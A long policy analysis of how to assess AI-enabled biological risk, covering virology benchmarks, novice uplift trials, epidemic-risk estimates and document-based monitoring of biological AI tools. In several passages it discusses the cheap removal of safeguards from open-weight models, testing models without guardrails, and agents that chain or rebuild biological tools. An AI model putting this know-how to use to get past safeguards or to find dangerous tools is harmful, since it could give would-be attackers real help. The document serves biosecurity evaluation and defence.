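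None of the nine measures in RAND's announcement is model assessment, but several depend on it. Managing access to sensitive systems, for example, requires determining which systems are sensitive. RAND's own team tested open-weight models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Those results help explain why safeguards for open-weight models are on the list. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which nobody could know without assessing the models.

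The strategy therefore supports spending on much more than assessment, but it does not show that assessment should wait. To prove that money should move from model tests to DNA screening, someone would need an estimate of how much harm each measure would prevent per dollar, and RAND's announcement does not include one.

### Why the other measures need assessment

Supporters of assessment reply that screening has to keep up with what AI makes possible. The National Academies warned that AI tools could already design toxins that might evade screening. ScholarPeer describes a study in which researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants that screening programs did not reliably catch. The researchers then patched the gap, so their assessment of biological tools improved screening.

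The problem may grow as tools improve. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists will be inadequate once people can easily design new organisms, although it considers that ability well beyond today's AI. Research rules face a similar difficulty. InnovATEBIO's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence* cites Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who notes that a new US National Institutes of Health policy covers computer-based work only if it involves an "entity of concern". He asks how anyone would know whether a virus that has never existed is one.

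This reply is convincing for tests of AI tools against screening programs. It gives less support to testing every frontier model on general laboratory knowledge, because a DNA company could not learn what to look for from a higher score.

Safeguards also need a trigger, so that governments restrict a biological tool only when the danger justifies it. The National Academies propose an "if-then" strategy that starts with new datasets, because a tool usually cannot learn an ability until someone has collected the data for it. If a dataset appears that clearly links viral sequences to virulence, evaluators should test whether models can predict virulence. If a model passes a threshold set in advance, officials should begin a risk assessment and consider safeguards.

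In the bread example, the trigger might be a public dataset linking thousands of yeast genomes to how well dough rises. Once it was published, specialists would test whether any tool could use the data to design a yeast that ruins dough. If one could, yeast suppliers would start checking for such strains. Before publication, nobody would need to run the test or restrict anything. This partly answers the complaint about cost, because a small team can watch for new data all year and call in specialists only when something changes. The team would miss data that a company or a state keeps secret.

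The last reply is that preparation takes time. RAND warns that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap while governments build their defences, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of the nine measures need more than four years. An assessment body also has to recruit experts, negotiate access and develop tests before it can produce useful results. It cannot fully make up for a late start, because a team founded in 2030 could not recruit people with 2026 levels of AI experience for a comparison.

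DNA screening and outbreak detection take years to build, as AI assessment does, so the need to start early does not determine which should come first. A new institution that starts early may also settle on poor tests and defend them. Its funders could reduce this risk by requiring it to retire tests that have become too easy or that laboratory studies have contradicted.

### How far the measures compete

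Many biosecurity experts want both AI assessment and other biosecurity measures. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, called in 2026 for investment in five areas: model evaluation and safeguards, disease surveillance, medical treatments and vaccines, attribution, and DNA screening that adapts to new threats.

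AI assessments and other biosecurity measures are more likely to compete for people than for money. A virologist who spends a month questioning a chatbot cannot spend that month improving a screening list or developing a vaccine. The money does not always come from the same budget. A law that required DNA companies to screen their orders would put much of the cost on the companies and their customers, while an uplift study needs a grant or a developer's money.

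The right balance also depends on which attackers a government fears most. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. A government worried mainly about states could reasonably put outbreak detection and attribution ahead of regular model tests. The tests are more useful to a government worried about individuals with little training, because it needs to know how much of the missing skill a model can now supply.

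## Whether test results show how large the risk is

By 2026 the best AI models outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory work, and novices with access to AI outscored virologists on some of the same questions. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the work about as rarely as novices with only the internet. Judging the danger from test results requires explaining this difference between written and laboratory results, and then estimating how much a gain in people's skill would raise the chance of an epidemic.

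### What a benchmark score measures

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the 322 troubleshooting questions that OpenAI used to test Astra, is the closest thing the field has to a common measure. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, relies on it because the major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum.

The virologists' average of about 22% understates their knowledge, because a candidate earns credit for a question only by judging every statement in it correctly. Suppose a virologist judges any single statement correctly 78% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she will get a six-statement question entirely right about 22% of the time (0.78^6 ≈ 0.225). Someone who judged 90% of single statements correctly would score about 53%, so a moderate gap in knowledge produces a wide gap in scores.

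The models' scores have risen steadily since OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 35%. TakeOverBench lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a higher score than any expert had achieved on the test, and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's own figure for Astra in September was 56%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each expert had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except colleagues and AI models. Many answered only some of the questions. Experts with more time and help from colleagues would probably do better, so the comparison shows only that models beat experts working alone under time pressure.

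### Novices at a computer

Peppin and colleagues' doubts rested partly on RAND's 2024 study of attack planning, which had only 15 teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's comparison of teams with and without a chatbot gave a p-value of 0.64. If the chatbot had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would have appeared 64% of the time. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it tested models from the summer of 2023.

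Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used models from 2025 and gave people up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI.

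The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI, so describing it as "times more accurate" slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' 22%. But o3, one of the models they could consult, scores 44% on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone also outscored novices with AI on most of the other benchmarks, and suggest that people were not using the models as effectively as they could. On a test of general molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, below the experts' 33%.

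AI gave no advantage on one long virology exercise, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers suspect that AI helps partly by finding the right source, and that they removed this benefit by giving everyone the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the exercise is weak evidence for any explanation.

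Most of the question-and-answer evidence comes from ten people. Each gave many answers, so the estimate for those ten is fairly precise, but another ten might use AI quite differently. Some participants across the study already had experience testing models and writing prompts. Participants knew when they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, again examined attack planning. Participants in the biological part had passed at least one university-level course in a subject such as microbiology but had no life sciences degree. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

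The graders sometimes rated the help in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert teacher's. But Amazon confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons, not biological ones, so help of that quality did not reliably lead to better plans. The study tested one company's model and provides little evidence about others. Nobody in the study had to carry out a step in a lab.

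### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In recollections published by METR (2026), a researcher describes joining the non-profit Active Site to find out whether the model's skill would help a novice do real laboratory work.

In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked even the AI summaries in search results.

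The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The organisers taught them laboratory safety and gave them a goal for each task, but no protocol. The people who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

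The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which involved the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The results on individual tasks looked better for AI. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

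The models were least useful for joining DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

The trial also suggests why benchmarks can overstate the help that novices get. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may leave out the detail that would explain why an experiment failed, or not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, people who used AI more did not do better in the cell task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

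Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller pilot in 2025. They had about ten employees with no laboratory experience try to make bacteria produce a precursor of human insulin, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. People with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but the group was so small that one person's unusually good result could account for the difference.

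The Bipartisan Commission claims that people with modest scientific backgrounds do significantly better with AI. The evidence for this is good for work on a computer but much weaker for work in the laboratory, because no published laboratory trial of novices appears to have used a model from 2026.

### How a null result can mislead

Active Site's trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices in the laboratory, though headlines could easily report its main result that way. Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed.

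Suppose AI doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. In two groups of 76 people, about five would succeed without AI and about ten with it. But chance typically moves the gap between the groups by three or four people in either direction. The expected gap of five could easily shrink to one or two, and the effect would go unnoticed.

Studies usually aim for 80% power, which means detecting an effect four times out of five. This requires an expected gap about 2.8 times as large as the typical chance variation, but in this example the gap is only 1.4 times as large. Recruiting four times as many people would quadruple the expected gap but only double the chance variation. The researchers would then need roughly 320 people in each group, with about 21 successes in one and 42 in the other. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, not for a change in either direction, and that easier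 standard would require about 250 people per group.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Before the trial, they expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

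Forecasters also expected too much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) to forecast the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help and underestimated how hard the work would be for everyone.

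The confidence interval is a better guide to AI's effect than the headline result. On the main measure, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered analysis, but it still describes the evidence better than "no effect" does. AI probably gave these novices a modest advantage, and a very large one is unlikely.

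### From a test result to a probability

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be an estimate of risk, because most people who gain the skill will never want to misuse it. Luca Righetti tries to estimate risk from uplift in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which he wrote for GovAI. He was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. He considers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His calculation excludes states and larger organisations.

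Righetti multiplies six numbers. The table shows his central estimate for each, with an arrow where the number changes once AI passes two thresholds. AI passes the first if a randomised trial shows that the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. It passes the second if it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

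| Assumption | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
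| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his formula uses it as a success rate, which fits his totals better. When AI helps with planning, his table leaves this row unchanged and instead doubles the number of people without doctorates who would try.

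Without help from AI, about 20,000 biologists with doctorates (150,000 × 20% × 67%) could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there would be 0.006 attacks a year. The graduates add 0.002 and everyone else adds 0.0007, for a total of about 0.009 a year, or one attack every 115 years. A fifth of the attacks would become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year. The same calculation with the higher numbers gives 1.4%.

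Righetti's own results are 0.15% without AI's help and 1.0% with AI past both thresholds. They differ from the hand calculation because he ran simulations in which each number varied over a range. The result with AI is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of about 85. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1% and 0.6%.

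The result of the hand calculation depends heavily on how much AI helps the graduates, because there are so many of them. If AI raised their ability from 1% to 3%, instead of to 11%, the calculation would give a risk of 0.7% a year instead of 1.4%. Biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the calculated risk before AI's help, while graduates account for more than 60% afterwards.

The number of people who would try affects the answer just as directly. If it were a tenth as large in every group, the 1.4% would fall to 0.14%. No test of an AI model can measure this number. Righetti rates the public evidence on it as low and notes that national security agencies may have private data.

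An error of that kind would lower the risk with and without AI by the same factor, so the risk would still be about eight times higher with AI. Test results are therefore better evidence of how many times the risk has grown than of how large it is. A government still needs to know how large it is to compare the danger from AI with other dangers, and will have to get much of that information from intelligence agencies and the history of terrorism.

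No trial has shown that a model passes Righetti's ten-point threshold. Despite its low power, Active Site's trial can help rule out a gain that large for the models of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates between its two groups runs from about ten points worse with AI to about seven points better. That excludes a gain of ten points but just includes a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the success rate.

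The trial's pooled estimate was that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed. If AI did the same for the laboratory work of everyone in the table and changed nothing else, the chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.17% to about 0.25% a year. At the upper end of the trial's interval, it would rise to 0.45%. These figures are rough, because an estimate for single tasks done by novices may not hold for a whole project or for trained biologists.

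The trial's conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some tasks. It paid participants by the hour, and 84% of them came to nearly every session. Righetti assumes that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months. But a few would persist for a year or more, and the trial could not show how much AI would help them. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a co-author of the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

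### When a test becomes too easy

Benchmarks that have become too easy are a particular problem for recurring assessment, which has to detect change. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports on three exercises that combine biology with programming. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on every attempt at one exercise, and two other models did the same on another, which involved writing code for a laboratory robot. On a chart covering several years, progress would seem to stop once models reached the maximum score, even if they kept improving.

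Percentiles and thresholds can stop distinguishing between models while raw scores still do. GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, which put it in the 100th percentile. Any better model will also be in the 100th percentile, although the best scores are still below 60% and have room to rise. OpenAI's threshold of 31% on this test was useful when models scored about 30%, but it no longer separates new models from one another. Evaluators running a long series of assessments should therefore record the raw scores.

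Even raw scores may level off well below 100%, because experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. If scores stall at 70%, an evaluator should have virologists check the questions models still get wrong before announcing that progress has slowed.

The evaluator eventually has to introduce a harder test, and scores on the new test cannot be compared directly with scores on the old one. Suppose a model scores 96% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and its successor scores 97% and 55%. Because both models took both tests, the evaluator can see that the successor is clearly better and that the old test barely registered the improvement. If the evaluator had switched tests between the two models, readers would see only a drop from 96% to 55%.

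When evaluators replace a test, they should run the old and new tests side by side for a while and run the new one on some older models. SecureBio calculates its Bio Capabilities Index by the same method as Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities. An index like this can keep results comparable when tests change, if enough models have scores on both the old and new tests. But new tests often measure something different, such as carrying out a long task instead of recalling facts. A smooth trend in the index can hide that change, so evaluators should report the scores on each test next to the index.

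Refusals can distort a series of test results just as badly. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test of work with dangerous human pathogens. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been easier than the rest. A series meant to track capability should therefore test versions of the models without guardrails.

### What a regular cycle could compare

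Benchmark scores are the easiest results to compare from year to year, as long as evaluators keep the questions, scoring and settings the same. Reasoning effort is the hardest setting to hold constant. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum effort to find the upper limit of what a model can do. But one model's maximum may use far more computation than another's. In its original GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plotted scores as a curve across effort levels, which lets readers compare two models at similar effort as well as at their best.

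Evaluators could update these comparisons within days of a model's release. The comparisons would show whether models are getting better at biology, but not how much more users can do as a result.

Studies like Zhang and colleagues' could measure that on a computer about once a year, with more participants and new questions of similar difficulty. People are also getting better at using AI, so novices might improve even if the models did not. An evaluator could separate the two causes by giving one group last year's model and another group this year's. An open-weight model would be the best baseline, because its parameters stay the same and no company can withdraw it.

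Laboratory trials are closer to the real problem than the other tests, but they are the hardest to repeat in a way that shows change over time. So few novices complete the whole workflow that tracking their share would require very large groups. The cell task is more promising, because about half of the internet group succeeded. With 76 people in each group, a trial would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to 75%. Counting the steps each person completes would provide more information than recording only whether they succeeded.

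GovAI proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict anything useful. It says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, more so than money. It also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Trials with only novices would miss any help that AI gives to biologists with doctorates, who account for most of the risk in Righetti's calculation before AI lowers the barrier for others.

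If the 2027 trial finds a bigger benefit from AI than the 2026 trial did, the difference includes the chance errors of both. Each trial would therefore need about twice as many participants to detect a change of a given size in the benefit as to detect a benefit of that size. Testing the old and new models side by side in one trial would require fewer extra participants, and would also ensure that both groups had the same equipment and the same kind of recruits.

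An assessment body should not track the annual probability of an epidemic as a separate series, because most of the inputs are judgements that testing cannot update. It could still rerun Righetti's calculation whenever a trial produced a new estimate of laboratory success. If it held the other five numbers fixed and published them, readers could tell whether a change in the result came from an experiment or from a revised judgement about terrorists.

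## What monitoring without direct testing can and cannot detect

Evaluators can repeat benchmarks and laboratory trials on a few dozen general-purpose models, but not on the more than one thousand biological tools. For most of those tools, the only feasible regular assessment is based on documents. Document-based assessment is good at detecting what developers deliberately publish, such as what a tool is for, who can get it and whether a new version is coming. It can also detect work that developers have not done. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

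Documents are poorer evidence of what a system could do for someone with other aims. An assessor who relies on them can miss a dangerous ability because nobody published it, the paper came late, nobody tried the dangerous use, or the ability appears only when several systems are used together.

### Missing and late documents

Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies keep many of their tools and data private. She worries more about open tools, since strangers cannot download private ones. But private tools can leak, and a state weapons programme would not publish its tools either. An assessor who works from papers cannot rate private tools, so a low count of dangerous tools is not evidence about them.

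When a developer releases a tool to only a few users, an assessor may know that it exists without knowing who will eventually be able to use it. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a catalogue of AI biology tools and their access terms, records whether users must pay for each tool. That field needs a "not reported" option for cases such as Google's AI co-scientist, which Google gave to a small group of scientists for testing.

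Monitoring can miss even published tools. Manlangit and colleagues compared two databases of AI models and found that the specialised one listed three relatives of the protein design program RFdiffusion, while the general one listed only the original. ProteinMPNN, another influential program, was missing from the dataset they relied on. A monitor that starts from general registries will miss such tools unless specialists in each branch of biology also search for them.

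Publication can also take a long time. In *Building Barricades*, Roehner, Bartley and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent for biological design that they built with funding from DARPA, a US military research agency. The paper was approved for release on 26 December 2025 but appeared online only in November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra between those dates, so the account was several model generations old when outsiders could first read it.

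How quickly monitoring detects a new model depends partly on what the assessor reads. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 introduced it in 2025, but *Nature* did not publish the article about it until March 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An assessor who follows announcements and code releases could have found the model months before one who waits for journal articles.

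### Abilities nobody had reported

Developers mostly report what they built a tool to do. If nobody has tried a harmful use, or checked whether a safeguard holds, the assessor has no result to read and has to guess.

RAND's 2026 study of open-weight general-purpose models filled a gap left by monitoring without direct testing. Guerra's team had to run the models to learn that they were about as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards could be removed cheaply. Guerra told RAND that many capable actors could remove them. A developer's description of its model as released, with refusals in place, could not have established these findings.

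OpenAI's earlier *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) was more reassuring. It examined how dangerous the company's open-weight model gpt-oss could become in biology in the worst case, and found that the model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High level. This doesn't conflict with RAND's finding, because OpenAI studied one model and RAND studied several, about a year later. But a reassuring result about open-weight models does not last long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months.

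The same document calls for worst-case assessments that cover an open-weight model after a malicious user has modified it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns this into a rule that an assessor could apply to published scores. An open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower score than a closed model, because its developer cannot control how people use it. It is hard to know how much lower that score should be. If the threshold for closed models were 50%, setting it at 40% for open ones would be a guess until someone had measured how far modification raises the score.

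Documents can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Some developers justify releasing a biological model openly by pointing out that they removed dangerous material from its training data. The UK AI Security Institute tested this safeguard on protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Filtering weakened the targeted ability without much damage to others, but, as with Evo 2, the safeguard would not necessarily survive further training. Even if a developer did filter the data, an assessor who takes this as proof of lasting safety will rate the tool's risk too low.

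### Agents that operate several tools

The Global Risk Index rates tools one at a time, but the Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that combining biological tools with AI agents may create capabilities that are hard to see when evaluators examine each separately. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

An agent can install and run a single tool for a novice, which is the change Zakaria warned about. It can also write the small programs that connect one tool to the next. It may also help experts do more than before by repeating the cycle of design, prediction and revision far more often than a person would.

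In the bread example, DoughFold proposes yeast enzymes. Suppose a second program predicts whether a strain will survive in a bakery, and a third plans baking experiments. The assessors rate each program amber or lower because none could ruin much bread by itself. However, an agent could use DoughFold to propose thousands of enzymes, the second program to discard strains that would die, and the third to plan test bakes for the rest. The danger comes from using the programs in sequence, which none of the three papers describes.

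Assessors cannot rate every combination of tools and agents. The 57 tools in the Index form 1,596 pairs, and trying each pair with seven agents would produce more than 11,000 cases, not counting combinations of three tools. To narrow these down, assessors need to know which agents can operate which tools.

Little was published on how well language models use biological tools until researchers ran tests. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a paper that introduces one such test, reports that nobody had systematically studied how well they use specialised biological models for dual-use protein work. In June 2026, RAND published an assessment of seven leading language models, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a stated function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when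 they had to infer the needed function from a scenario, and refusals did not fully explain the drop.

The researchers then had agents operate two biological tools on small practice tasks. The agents completed many of the first steps, but most could not finish the tasks correctly every time. They often mishandled data or lost track of the task when working alone. Newer agents may well avoid these mistakes, so evaluators would need to repeat the test with each generation.

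Agents also make it less useful to know who has access to a tool, which is one of the facts that documents record best. The Forum warns that an agent may approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. GPT-5.6 Sol has already done something similar by rebuilding published tools for SecureBio. If an agent could rebuild DoughFold from its paper, the program's reach score of 1 would be too low, even if the Belgian laboratory still read every request.

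### Evidence between reading and a full test

Assessors can fill some of these gaps without asking a system to do anything dangerous. In one of RAND's practice tasks, agents used a protein design tool to redesign a harmless stand-in, the green fluorescent protein that makes some jellyfish glow. The researchers scored the designs by computer, partly by checking how many of the protein's critical amino acids each one preserved. A task like this shows whether an agent can run the software and produce a sensible design with it.

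A result from a stand-in protein may not carry over to a dangerous one. Lee and colleagues found that the agents' reliability depended on the protein. Giving the agents more biological detail generally helped with a fluorescent protein, but many models appeared to do worse with more detail on a viral protein. An evaluator who had tested only the fluorescent protein might have concluded that knowledgeable users get better results from agents in general. Several stand-ins of varying difficulty would be a better guide than one.

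If nobody has tested a general-purpose model in biology, an assessor can look up its general benchmark scores and see how models with similar scores did on biological tests. This takes minutes and involves no dangerous questions. But a protein design tool has no general score to start from, and a model with unusual biological training may not follow the trend. Refusals are not a good substitute for measurement either. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a model's refusals were a poor guide to the functional risk of the protein sequences it produced.

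Developers sometimes infer a new model's capabilities from those of the previous one. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the refusal test that SecureBio used, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in dangerous biology. Anthropic then acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed 4.7. Each comparison may be reasonable, but a series of them can hide slow growth. If five successive models each gain three points, the total gain is 15 points, even though no release looks much more capable than the last. Assessors who rely on such comparisons should therefore periodically compare new models with a fixed baseline.

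Developers record more about their tests than they publish. For example, *BioTIER* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert level for weapons risks but not the critical level. An assessor with the full test records could see how close the model came to the critical level, how many attempts it had and which tasks it failed, but would still depend on the company having chosen the right tests.

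Records of what customers do are harder to replace, because no benchmark or paper can show what people are attempting. Anthropic discovered the scientists it blocked in September partly because its models run on its own systems, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. No company can monitor use in this way when a model runs on a stranger's computer. The Forum adds that signs of misuse by agents may be spread across tool calls, code and data access, so a company that searches only its chat logs could miss them.

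Experts know about unpublished tools, failed experiments and programs that work less well than their papers claim. Their numerical estimates need more caution, as the forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial showed. A recurring assessment could have experts predict the results of planned tests, track their accuracy, and give more weight to those who predicted well.

When secrecy is the obstacle, an evaluator can test a model in a sealed computing environment without either side seeing the other's secrets. Suppose a baking company has a private model that diagnoses failed loaves, and an evaluator has 200 questions that she wants to keep secret from the company. Both encrypt their files and send them to a computer whose processor can isolate a program from everyone, including the machine's owner. The processor issues a signed statement identifying exactly which program it is running. Once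 both sides have checked that it is the program they approved, they release their keys. The program runs the questions through the model, grades the answers, sends out only the total (say, 140 correct), and erases everything else.

The company could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses. To prevent this, the program can also report a digital fingerprint of the model file, which an auditor compares with the company's working copy. The two sides should agree on large batches and a fixed number of runs, because a company that saw its results one question at a time might work out what the test contains. They also have to trust the maker of the processor.

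When the arrangement reveals only a total score, nobody can read the answers to find out whether a model that got only 40 questions right lacked the ability or misunderstood the format. The arrangement also suits fixed questions better than red-teaming, where each question depends on the last answer. It is most useful for proprietary systems, because an evaluator can run an open-weight tool on her own computer and keep her questions there.

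### When to move from reading to testing

Assessors need a rule for deciding which tools need more than reading, and when to stop. One starting point is the order that Smith and colleagues proposed, from reading to red-teaming to automated tests. Roehner and colleagues propose continuous monitoring followed by increasingly strict gates. The two proposals can be combined into a sequence of five steps.

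1. Watch. Software searches publications, websites and social media for new tools and datasets, much as RAND plans for its Observatory, and experts add what they hear. Anything new or substantially changed goes on to triage.
2. Triage. Roehner and colleagues would pass on only tools that are both accessible and distinct from those already known. The assessors set the rest aside.
3. Expert review. Specialists read the documents and talk to the developers. If this gives them enough evidence for a decision, they act or close the case without a test. If the tool looks worrying but the evidence is inconclusive, they send it for testing.
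4. Limited direct test. Testers find out whether a person with a stated level of skill could install the tool, then whether that person could run it, and then whether it would produce a worrying kind of result. They use harmless stand-ins wherever possible and stop as soon as the answer is clearly no.
5. Repeatable test. If the testers find a worrying ability, they turn the task into an automated test for later tools of the same type. A worrying score sends a tool back to step 4.

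If the Index had sent every red and amber tool to the fourth step, it would have tested 28 of the 1,131 tools it found. A specialised group could manage that number, though each test could still take weeks.

The triage rule should change to keep a tool on the watch list if it fails only because outsiders cannot get it, since its developers may release it later, as DoughFold's did. The questions about installing and running a tool also need repeating, because agents are taking over that work. Testers should try the fourth step both with and without a leading agent and reopen closed cases when a much better agent appears.

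The sequence saves effort by testing only where a document or an expert has raised a concern, so an ability that nobody has reported will never trigger a test. Testing some tools that the assessors considered safe would address this gap.

### Counting what the ratings miss

If testers examined only the tools rated red, they would learn how often the assessors raise false alarms but not how often they overlook a danger. Testers also need a random sample of the tools rated as needing no action. They should not know the ratings in advance, because a tester who expects to find something dangerous may try harder to find it.

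Suppose testers confirm worrying abilities in nine of the 13 red tools and in one of ten tools drawn at random from the 29 that needed no action. The 29 would then contain about three such tools. Excluding the amber group, about 12 tools would have worrying abilities, and the red rating would have missed about a quarter of them. A government could use that figure to decide how far to rely on the ratings.

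If testers found nothing in a sample of ten of the 29 tools, as many as six of the 29 could still have worrying abilities, at 95% confidence. Testing twenty and finding nothing would reduce that to two. The assessors could also have missed dangerous tools before they gave any ratings, since 310 shortlisted tools went unscored and another 764 never reached the shortlist. Testing a few tools from each of these groups would help show at which stage dangerous tools were missed.

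Direct tests are an imperfect standard for judging the ratings. Tests that use stand-in tasks can check the assessors' view of what a tool can do, but they can't show whether it would help anyone cause an epidemic. Testers should run both the version the assessors rated and the current one. Otherwise they might mistake an ability added in an upgrade for one the assessors missed.

As a less expensive first check, assessors could write down the result they expect from a tool's documents alone before an organisation such as RAND or AISI publishes a test of it. After twenty or thirty predictions, readers would know which kinds of ability the assessors judge well from documents and which they tend to misjudge.

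### Whether to publish the ratings

The usual argument for keeping the names of red tools secret is that a list would spare a malicious reader much of the search. RAND's results partly weaken this argument. If an agent can name a suitable tool for a stated function about 80% of the time, a user who already knows what function he needs gains little from a list. But the models were worse at identifying which function a scenario required, and a risk rating supplies part of that judgement. The reasons behind each rating therefore deserve more protection than the names, although the names should still be protected.

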